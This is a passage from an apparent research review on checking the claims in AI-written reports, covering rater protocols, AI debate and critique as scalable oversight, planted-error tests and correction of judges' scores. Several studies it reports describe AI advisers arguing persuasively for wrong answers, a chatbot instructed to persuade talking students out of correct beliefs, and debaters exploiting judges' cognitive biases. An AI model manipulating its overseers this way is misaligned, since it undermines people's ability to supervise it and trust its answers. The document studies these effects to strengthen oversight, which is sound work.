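In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried combining people and AI on a wider range of questions. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also led this one. The 1,886 questions came from nine existing tests, including factual searches, graduate-level science, long stories and the detection of deception. GPT-5 mini and more than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered them.

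The main comparison covered 952 of these questions. The AI was right on 68.9% of them, and people's majority vote was right on 49.9%. The best method of choosing between the two was right on 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. The study had almost no chance of distinguishing a gain that small from luck.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing whichever was right would have raised the score to 77.8%. But the AI was nearly as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted its mistakes no better than chance.

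The formula for the gain explains most of the contrast with the DeepMind study. In the DeepMind study, people beat the AI by 10.8 points on the cases where it was least sure. In the new study, people were right on 28.4% of the low-confidence questions and the AI on 37.7%, so handing those questions to people would have made the results worse. The doubtful cases in the DeepMind study were often things an ordinary person could look up, while those in the new study were often difficult for everyone.

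Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, barely above the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance. It is milder than in the DeepMind study, since people did no worse than they would have unaided, but they did not become much better at catching mistakes.

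On factual search questions, which are more relevant to evaluating reports, people did well when a single search could settle the answer, while the AI did better when several linked searches were needed. Another method broke each question into parts and asked people to answer the parts the AI was unsure about. It raised their accuracy by 10 points on low-confidence search questions but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. These subsets were small, so the exact figures mean little.

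The studies suggest that non-experts help most when the AI flags the right claims as doubtful and someone outside the field can understand the evidence. Only some claims in a research report are suitable. A non-expert can check the date of a competition inquiry against a government timetable, but is poorly equipped to judge whether a study of ADHD medications adequately allowed for patients' earlier health. On a question like that, 20 minutes of searching could easily make a rater more confident but no better informed.

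### How people check when nobody tells them to

Many people say they already check what AI tells them. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 usable answers to an open question about checking, 75% described checking at least some of the time.

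But only 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and some of the rest may have done little more than reread it. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. A non-expert who does this will miss errors that sound plausible. The reasons people gave for not checking included that it takes time and defeats the purpose of using AI. These are self-reports, so people may check less than they say.

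Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. They preferred reminders to verify the results, and some wanted to know exactly how. Raters also need to be reminded to verify the AI's answers and told exactly how to do it.

### A rating protocol

The procedure below combines the methods that worked in these studies. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Collect the evidence and hide the AI's opinion.** A program or another person gathers quotations for and against the claim. The rater sees them with each source's publisher and date, and can open the full source in the same window. The AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence stay hidden.
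2. **Look for a reason to reject the claim.** Before searching further, the rater writes down what would show it to be false, such as a later study with a different result, and then looks for that. This is meant to counter the habit of treating a failed search as confirmation.
3. **Record a verdict before seeing anyone else's.** Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance. The decision should follow some reading. Recchia's participants also gave an estimate before they saw the AI's answer, but they hadn't yet looked at any evidence, so it was mostly a guess.
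4. **Allow "cannot tell".** The rater can answer "true", "false", "disputed" or "cannot tell", and gives a reason for the last one: no evidence, no access to the source, or not enough knowledge to understand it. The DeepMind study counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, which is reasonable when measuring accuracy but would push raters in ordinary use to guess.
5. **Use at least three raters.** They work separately, and the majority verdict stands. If there is no majority, the claim counts as unresolved.
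6. **Reveal the AI's verdict last.** If it conflicts with the majority, another rater reviews the evidence without knowing which side the AI took. The evaluator keeps the original verdicts, so that it is possible to see how often people changed their minds and whether they were right to do so.

If there are too many claims for this, the AI's confidence can help decide which ones people should check. The evaluator should still send them a random sample of the claims the AI is sure about, since most of the remaining errors in the DeepMind study were among those claims.

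Suppose an AI checker flags six of Report A's 40 claims as doubtful. The evaluator adds ten claims chosen at random from the other 34 and has three raters each check all 16. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw quotations took about four minutes per sentence. At that speed, the 48 ratings would take a little over three hours. At 25 minutes each, the pace of Huang's specialists, they would take 20 hours.

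If the raters had time for all 40 claims, they might find 28 true, three false and nine that they could not judge. Assuming their verdicts on the other 31 are right, the report's error rate would be between 7.5%, if all nine are true, and 30%, if all nine are false. Publishing both figures is more honest than making the raters guess. The evaluator can also send the nine unjudged claims to a specialist, who may be willing to look at nine claims but not at a whole report.

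## Letting AI systems argue before a judge who does not know the answer

Even careful raters will be unable to judge some claims, such as the nine in Report A. One AI system can then defend the claim and another attack it, while a person who doesn't know the answer reads both sides and decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A simpler method, critique, uses a single system to list an answer's flaws.

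### Why an opponent should help

The argument for debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. An opponent needs to find only one piece of evidence that conflicts with a false claim, while the defender has to explain away everything the opponent finds. The judge only has to decide whether a particular passage contradicts the claim, without searching the literature.

Debate requires quotations that the judge can verify, because otherwise the side with the wrong answer could invent its evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this with a language model as the judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judge was least accurate when debaters could only make arguments, more accurate when they could add verified quotations, and most accurate when it saw the quotations alone. That fits the DeepMind finding that people did better with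 evidence alone than with an AI's verdicts.

### Four trials with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people argue about science-fiction stories. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. Each turn, a debater could show the judges up to 250 characters of the story, which the software highlighted as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers call this setup "consultancy".

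Khan and colleagues used similar stories but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo. Their 21 human judges made 953 judgements. With model judges, the team found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate.

These early trials gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't read, but two newer ones were closer to ordinary fact-checking. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges first heard from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten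 little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden text and no special access to the answers.

The table shows how often judges chose the right answer out of two.

| Trial | Before any argument | After a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, human debaters (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden stories, AI debaters (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
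| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known technologies (2026) | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate led by nine or ten points in every trial, but accuracy was much lower in the two newer ones. The 2026 result is also weaker than it looks. Carro and colleagues emphasise that debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) to 57.6% (53 of 92). But 41.3% is worse than guessing, so accuracy would be expected to rise to 50% if the judges had just guessed again. The 95% range for the final figure is 47% to 67%, which includes 50%, and chance could also explain the gap between debate and the single adviser.

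Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. In Khan's trial, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. In the 2026 trial, only 28% of the sample reported at least 85% confidence after a debate, and those people were right 75% of the time. An evaluator could therefore treat low-confidence verdicts as unresolved.

Michael and colleagues also examined why judges went wrong. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side neglected important evidence, which happened in 46% of mistakes. A quarter of the mistakes in debates came after only one round, before either side could reply to the other.

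### An adviser without an opponent

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. But a good chatbot should be right more than half the time, so these trials probably exaggerate the benefit of adding an opposing adviser.

Rahman and colleagues' data make it possible to estimate by how much. Combining their subgroups, judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when the adviser was wrong. If an adviser is right a share q of the time, the judges' accuracy should be:

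0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This gives about 60% when q is 0.5. When q is 0.7, it gives 70%, the same as debate, and with a more accurate adviser the judges would do better without an opponent. (The formula assumes that advisers make their mistakes on questions of average difficulty. Real mistakes probably fall on harder ones.)

Debate may still be better for catching errors. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models as judges and looked separately at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Adding an opponent did not raise overall accuracy, but the judges noticed wrong answers much more often and rejected somewhat more right ones.

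*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that people often don't learn which advisers to distrust. In the study, students discussed five science and reasoning questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, who had been unsure of the answer. Students who never learned the correct answers adopted the chatbot's position on the fifth question 90% of the time if it had been right on the first four, and 89% of the time if it had been wrong on all four.

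Feedback helped. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95% and 61%. A larger experiment with 420 students ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly and with high confidence. With feedback, the chatbot talked 67% of students out of the right answer if it had been reliable before and 21% if it had been unreliable. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

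These were short conversations with a chatbot instructed to persuade, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The study also tested whether truth is easier to argue for. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the chatbot was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth if the person was 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more if the person was 50% confident. A non-expert judging a specialist claim will usually be closer to 50% confident, so the judge's own sense of what is plausible offers little protection, and the opposing AI system has to supply the evidence the judge lacks.

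### When the judge can see the evidence

Debate helps less when the judge can read the source. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. When only the debaters could see an article, most judges did better with debate than unaided, but better still when they read the article themselves. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly. A rater who can understand the cited page should therefore read it before asking two systems to argue about it.

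Results with newer models are much the same. Carro and colleagues also used models as judges, without giving them any prior beliefs. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of three other commercial models barely changed or improved slightly.

Combining several judges' votes improved accuracy only slightly. When people judged separately and the researchers weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But individuals in the same trials were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so voting added only about four points. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three small language models scored 89.61% and the best single model 89.55%, because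 the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes.

### One critic instead of two debaters

A single critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems and a second copy of it assess each solution and give reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The critique improved the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

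In the three successful pairs, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. The critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critique. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked much less when it had a critique to read. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, but the drop in checking resembles the over-reliance found in people.

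AI critics find many concrete errors in research papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors researchers had planted, and all the models together caught 83.3%. People wrote 80% of the comments about novelty or the paper as a whole. An evaluator could therefore use several critics to look for factual errors but should not rely on them to judge whether a report answers the right question.

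Critics also raise false alarms. In a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents said that AI reviews caught technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained of nitpicking and misreadings. A critique may also influence its readers' overall opinion. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a test in which four people who had read the same AI critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, compared with the original reviewers' 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish an effect, but the result is another reason for raters to record their own verdict before reading a critique.

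### A debate about one claim in Report A

Most of these trials used a short question with two possible answers, one of them right. A report contains many claims, none with a ready-made alternative. "True" and "false" are often a poor pair of options, because the best verdict may be that the claim needs qualification. The evidence may also be spread over many documents, so both sides can quote accurately and still mislead by leaving things out. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would carry over to debates that draw on the published scientific literature.

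Judges can also fall for arguments that play on cognitive biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates about short mystery stories. When one debater used such an argument, judges who explained their decision sided with that debater 62% of the time (121 of 196).

Holding a debate on every claim would therefore be unwise. Judges in the COVID-19 trial were right 70% of the time overall. If judges were that accurate on true and false claims alike, debates on all 40 claims in Report A would lead them to reject about three of the four false claims, but also about 11 of the 36 true ones.

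Suppose instead that raters can't agree on a single claim, that ADHD medications do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Report A cites the 2011 study. A debate could run as follows:

1. **Set the positions.** One system argues that the claim is accurate as written, and the other that the report should qualify or withdraw it. The judge can also answer "cannot tell".
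2. **Collect evidence.** Each system searches separately and saves the pages it uses. A program marks a quotation as verified only if the exact words appear on the saved page. As in the rating protocol, the judge can open the full text.
3. **Open the debate.** The systems write 150 words each without seeing the other's statement. The defender quotes the 2011 study's finding of no increase in serious events, and the challenger quotes the modest increase in cardiovascular disease from the 2024 study.
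4. **Reply.** The defender points out that the 2024 study counted a broader range of conditions, so it doesn't refute the claim. The challenger accepts this but replies that the claim has no time limit, while the study behind it had a shorter follow-up.
5. **Decide.** The judge opens both studies and checks how long each one lasted and which conditions it counted. If the quotations are fair, the verdict is that the claim needs a qualification.

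The evaluator then repeats the debate with new judges and has the two systems switch sides. If the verdict changes, one system may be the better debater, and the claim stays unresolved.

The debate could easily fail if the challenger didn't find the 2024 study. The challenger could then object only that the 2011 study was old, and most judges would probably side with the defender. The evaluator should record that result as "no successful objection" and not as proof that the claim is accurate.

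Sessions in the COVID-19 trial took about 11 minutes. With three judges for each of the two versions of the debate, one claim would take 66 minutes of judging, and the nine claims that Report A's raters couldn't judge would take about ten hours. A faster approach is to have a system that is free to agree with the report critique all nine claims first, and then hold debates only on those that draw a serious objection and that the main conclusion depends on.

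## Testing the checker and correcting the score for its errors

All checkers make mistakes, whether they are debate judges, raters or programs. An evaluator who knows how often a checker is wrong, and in which direction, can correct the final score for these errors. Evaluators usually test a checker by comparing the checker's verdicts with an expert's. But the expert may be wrong where the two disagree, and they may also agree because both made the same mistake.

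Huang and colleagues tested their checker, DeepFact-Eval, on 200 claims from ExpertQA, an older collection of AI answers labeled by specialists. The checker matched only 110 of the labels, or 55%. The researchers judged that 14 of the 90 disagreements involved sentences with no checkable claim. They had experts re-examine 30 of the other 76 without seeing the original label or the checker's verdict, and the experts agreed with the checker on 28.

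This doesn't prove that the checker was right, because the experts could use search engines and language models and may have found the same misleading evidence as the checker. Nobody re-examined the 110 matching labels, so the review could only improve the checker's score. Even so, 55% was clearly a poor estimate of its accuracy.

### Specialists and planted errors

Known-answer claims, for which the evaluator already knows the correct verdict, give a more direct test. The evaluator mixes them with ordinary claims so that the checker can't tell them apart. Huang and colleagues made most of theirs by changing real sentences from research reports to make them false, copying the kinds of mistakes they had seen research systems make when collecting evidence, analysing it and generalising from it.

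| Kind of error | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Credits one finding about antibiotic resistance to a 2025 paper and another to a 2012 paper | Swaps the two papers |
| Analysis | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 cells |
| Generalisation | Persistence was one of several factors linked to better listening scores in language learners | Persistence was the main factor, and motivation and age hardly mattered |

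The researchers made the false claims by changing sentences. They only had to confirm that each change had made the sentence false, which is much easier than finding out whether an unfamiliar sentence is true. For the true claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic, and had both a language model and a person confirm that the source supported them. About a month after the annotation ended, the specialists saw how the researchers had made the claims and agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts.

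The specialists got only 60.8% of the known-answer claims right, even though the conditions favoured them. They had written the research questions themselves, in their own fields, and had chosen the reports they felt most confident about. They also knew that there were hidden test claims and that their full pay depended on passing.

That figure mainly measures how often the specialists missed false claims. Of the 143 known-answer claims in the test set, 120 (84%) were deliberately false, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists judged 87 correctly and 56 incorrectly. Because only 23 claims were true, they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones (28%). If they made no mistakes on the true claims, they accepted 56 of the false ones (47%).

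The same people would score much higher on an ordinary report. Suppose 10% of a report's claims are false, and a checker approves every true claim but misses 47% of the false ones. The checker would be right 95% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs separate accuracy figures for true and false claims. The 60.8% combines them in proportions that few real reports would have.

### Letting checkers dispute the labels

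If specialists miss this many errors, their labels are a shaky standard for scoring anyone else. Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure called audit-then-score, which lets a checker challenge a label before the label counts against it:

1. Specialists give each claim a verdict and, in later rounds, a written reason. These form the first version of the label set.
2. A checker judges the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict and the evidence for it.
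3. An auditor compares the two sets of reasons and accepts the new verdict only if its evidence is stronger.
4. The team updates the labels and publishes the result as a new version.
5. The team scores the checker against the new version.

For example, the claim about ADHD medications and heart disease might be labeled "supported" because of the 2011 study. A checker could dispute the label by citing the 2024 study, and the auditor would read both studies before deciding whether to accept the dispute. If a checker agrees with 80 of 100 labels and the auditor accepts eight of its 20 disputes, its score rises from 80% to 88%.

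The specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger checker in each round. They knew that both the checker and their own earlier verdicts could be wrong, but they didn't know how good each checker was.

| Round | Checker under audit | Accuracy on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
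| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

By the end, the labels were wrong on 13 of the 143 known-answer claims, so at most 11% of the planted errors remained. The three audit rounds together took about a third of the experts' time. An evaluator with a smaller budget could skip some disputes. In a replay of the data, auditing a random 75% of the disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, and auditing 25% gave 76.2%.

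The researchers also recorded who corrected whom. Their published percentages match the first audit round, and the table gives them as numbers of claims.

| Specialist at first | Checker | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

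When the checker disagreed with the specialists, they accepted 32 of its 40 correct verdicts and rejected 19 of its 23 wrong ones. Their accuracy with the checker was 80.4%, compared with 72.7% for the checker alone and 60.8% for the specialists alone. The non-expert raters in the DeepMind study did much worse when the AI's verdict was wrong. The difference could be because the specialists knew the field or because they had recorded their own verdicts first.

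The procedure sends only disagreements to the auditor, so nobody corrected the 16 claims that both had got wrong. A shared mistake like this remains until a later checker disputes it. The study also had no group that reviewed its own verdicts again without a checker, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time rather than the checkers' evidence.

Auditors may not need to be experts. When the researchers had AI checkers audit one another, every pairing did better on claims with known answers than the audited checker had alone. It made little difference whether the stronger checker audited the weaker one or the reverse, which suggests that the quality of the evidence mattered more than the auditor's skill.

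### Labels that drift towards the checker

A weakness of audit-then-score is that a checker's score can only rise when the auditor accepts its disputes, even if those disputes are wrong. If a checker argues persuasively for a wrong verdict and the auditor accepts it, that verdict becomes the label and the checker is marked correct. Later checkers that search and reason in the same way will then look accurate too.

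As a safeguard, Huang and colleagues monitor accuracy on the hidden known-answer claims, whose correct verdicts stay fixed. They also propose that experts re-audit the labels once updates affect more than 5% of the verdicts, and that anyone who reports a score name the version of the labels. They tried accepting a change only when both a human auditor and an AI auditor approved it. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered it slightly in the third, from 90.9% to 90.2%, because it also blocked some good corrections.

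The known-answer claims work well for detecting labels that become too lenient but poorly for detecting labels that become too strict, because only 23 of the claims are true. If the labels drifted towards rejecting any claim whose evidence was hard to find, accuracy on the known-answer claims would hardly fall. An evaluator who wants to detect drift in both directions needs many more true claims in the test.

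### Building a test without knowing the subject

Someone without expertise can still plant errors, as long as the starting text is reliable. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, automated the process for 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers mostly from Wikipedia. Their program works in stages:

1. A language model rewords the correct answer without changing its meaning.
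2. A parser picks out names, quantities and other factual details.
3. The program drops details that already appear in the question.
4. A language model ranks the rest by importance, and the program keeps roughly the top 80%.
5. The program divides these details into four groups, each with a mixture of important and minor ones.
6. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible falsehoods, producing four versions that get steadily worse.

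The first altered version of one answer about American independence changes the date of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The next changes it to 1781, and in the last, the colonies escape Spanish rule.

The researchers tested whether a model could plant errors as well as a person. Two evaluators compared 80 pairs of altered answers, one altered by the model and one by a human expert, without knowing which was which. They expressed no overall preference on 82.5% of the pairs. But they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in quality.

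Gharsallah and colleagues then gave all 500 answers to several scoring methods. A good method should give lower scores to answers with more errors, so the best possible correlation between scores and errors is −1. Language models that scored whole answers reached between −0.62 and −0.74. RAGAS, a tool that splits an answer into claims and compares them with the claims in the correct answer, reached −0.87, but it ran on a different model, which may explain part of its lead. Llama 3.3 allows a fairer comparison because it was tested in both kinds of method. It reached −0.74 when it judged whole answers and −0.83 when it only split them into claims and a small specialised model compared the claims.

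This supports checking a report claim by claim, but every method in the experiment was given the correct answer, which isn't available when checking a real report. Ranking five versions of the same answer is also easier than finding a single error. Some of the planted errors could be noticed without knowing any history. One version dates the Declaration to 5 August and says Congress voted for independence "several days earlier, on July 2", although those dates are more than a month apart. The experiments date from 2025, so current judges may do better.

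An evaluator can make a similar test by hand. Official statistics, court records and the summaries of review articles are good sources of plainly stated facts. The evaluator turns each fact into a claim that makes sense alone, then alters some of the claims by changing one detail, such as a date, a direction, a condition or the name of the study. The true claims need rewording too, because a checker that searches the web could otherwise recognise them by finding the exact sentence. Each altered claim needs a final check against the source, since changing "304,000" to "about 300,000" doesn't make a claim false.

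Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the evaluator usually can't tell which. Adding confirmed errors from earlier reports makes the test more realistic. So does rewriting sentences from the report under evaluation, as Huang and colleagues did, because the test claims then share the report's subject and style.

### How well AI judges match experts

*NewsBench* shows how much a test's result can depend on the rule for calling a claim false. Its experts had to mark a claim "false" if evidence clearly contradicted it and "true" otherwise, even when the claim was ambiguous. Their agreement was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 when they classified the type of source an answer cited. They often agreed about the facts but not about how strictly to read the claim. One example was the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a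 serious legitimacy deficit, which depends on how many states count as "most".

The benchmark's AI judge, which could search the web, reached a macro F1 of 0.69 against verdicts that senior experts had settled. It tended to reject claims that experts accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 such cases and found that in 60% the judge was right or had identified a real ambiguity. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

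This makes the judge look better than its F1 score does, but the review covered only one kind of disagreement. Calling an ambiguous claim false was also a mistake under the benchmark's rule, though it might be defensible elsewhere. An evaluator should decide how to treat ambiguous claims before testing a checker, or allow a separate verdict for them.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same organisation, Forum AI, describes a general method that requires a scoring system to pass two tests. Experts who work separately must reach an agreement of at least 0.67, and the AI judge must then score an F1 above 0.70 against their settled verdicts. Judgements about source quality and political neutrality passed. The paper leaves factual accuracy to later work, but the agreement figures from *NewsBench* fall well short on the first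 test. The result on the second test depends on how F1 is averaged. The macro F1 of 0.69 just fails, while the F1 weighted towards the more common verdict, 0.75, passes.

Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether a judge needs expert guidance. When asked to pick out poor sources, an AI judge given the experts' standards agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, while two AI agents that wrote their own standards reached 0.03 and 0.30. The first judge had a large advantage because the experts had defined what counted as a poor source. The comparison shows that guidance helps a judge apply a particular standard, but not that the standard is right. The researchers acknowledge that expert consensus isn't the same as truth.

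Long reports are harder still to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven models on research reports, surveys, stories and other texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens, or several thousand words. Each model was tested with and without scoring rubrics and reference material. Accuracy averaged 56.4% across all combinations and reached 67.4% in the best one. For most of the texts, "accuracy" meant matching experts' scores or preferences, so some apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

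In one part of the benchmark, where the questions had definite answers, the judges read a long chain of reasoning and decided whether its final answer was correct. They were right 54.9% of the time without help and 81.7% of the time when they could compare it with the correct answer. The gain shows how much judges depend on reliable evidence, which they lack when nobody knows the answer.

A checker can also miss a failure to answer the question when the answer is long. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The model Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

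Some judges were also inconsistent. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier choice on 55.6% of the pairs, and Kimi-K2.6 on 23.3%. Newer models are stronger, but an evaluator can repeat this test on any judge in a few minutes without any knowledge of medicine.

### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows a checker's error rates can use simple arithmetic to remove their average effect from the score. In the earlier example, a checker accepts 32 of Report A's 40 claims (80%) and 48 of Report B's 80 (60%). Suppose the checker has also been tested on known-answer claims, and it accepted 45 of the 50 true ones and rejected 40 of the 50 false ones. Its sensitivity, the share of true claims it accepts, is then 0.9, and its specificity, the share of false claims it rejects, is 0.8.

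The claims a checker accepts are a mixture of true claims it judged correctly and false claims it missed:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Report A, this is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.70, or 0.86. For Report B, it is 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

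The two scores move in opposite directions because the reports have different shares of true claims. Most of A's claims are true, so the checker has more chances to reject a true claim than to accept a false one. On average, it would wrongly reject about three claims and wrongly accept one in A, and wrongly reject about five and wrongly accept seven in B. With these error rates, the raw score is right only when 67% of the claims are true.

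The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which claims the checker got wrong. About three of the eight claims that the checker rejected in Report A are probably true, but someone still has to look at the evidence to find out which ones.

### Why the uncertainty grows

A corrected score is less precise than the raw one. The evaluator has checked a limited number of claims and has estimated the checker's error rates from a limited test. Lee and colleagues combine both sources of uncertainty in one standard error:

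SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The checker judged n claims in the report, and the test contained m₁ true and m₀ false claims. The last term, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the claims are true. In the example it is 0.7, and dividing by it makes the standard error of θ at least 1.4 times that of p.

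The table shows 95% ranges for the two reports, with the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend. The ranges assume that the claims are a sample of what each system writes.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 80% (65–90%) | 60% (49–70%) |
| Corrected, with 50 true and 50 false test claims | 86% (63–100%) | 57% (38–75%) |
| Corrected, with 250 true and 250 false test claims | 86% (64–100%) | 57% (41–72%) |

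Making the test five times as large helps only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from each report having only 40 or 80 claims. The true ranges are probably wider, since claims in the same report aren't independent. The difference between the reports grows from 20 points to 29, but its 95% range is about 4 to 53.

The mixture of true and false test claims also affects the width of the range. The correction still works if half the test claims are false and only a tenth of the report's claims are, provided that the checker judges both sets equally well, so the evaluator can choose the mixture that gives the narrowest range. Lee and colleagues point out that several other correction methods don't have this advantage. For a report like A, where the checker accepts 80% of the claims, their formula suggests about three true test claims for every false one, almost the reverse of the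 mixture in the DeepFact test.

Using an expert to check a system's claims directly is sometimes more precise than using them to correct the checker's score. Suppose an expert is willing to label 100 claims. The evaluator could use the labels to measure the checker's errors, or have the expert label 100 random claims from the system's reports and estimate its accuracy from those alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods, assuming that the automatic checker could judge as many claims as needed. If the checker is equally good on true and false claims, it has to be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise at any level of system accuracy. With a checker that is right 90% of the time, the correction is more precise only if between 17% and 83% of the system's claims are true, so direct checking is better for a system whose claims are 90% true. The correction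 is more useful to an evaluator who has no expert but can easily plant errors.

Researchers have begun to use this correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers' comments were similar. In a test of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. To calculate the uncertainty, they resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times and varied the error rates each time. Resampling whole papers allowed for the similarity between comments on the same paper.

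### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rates on the test claims and on the report. *NewsBench* shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Its published averages imply that the AI judge rejected about 27% of the test claims that experts considered true and about 77% of those they considered false. At those rates, it would reject about 27% of the claims in a large collection even if all of them were true. But on about 12,500 answers from four AI models, it rejected fewer than 5% of each model's claims.

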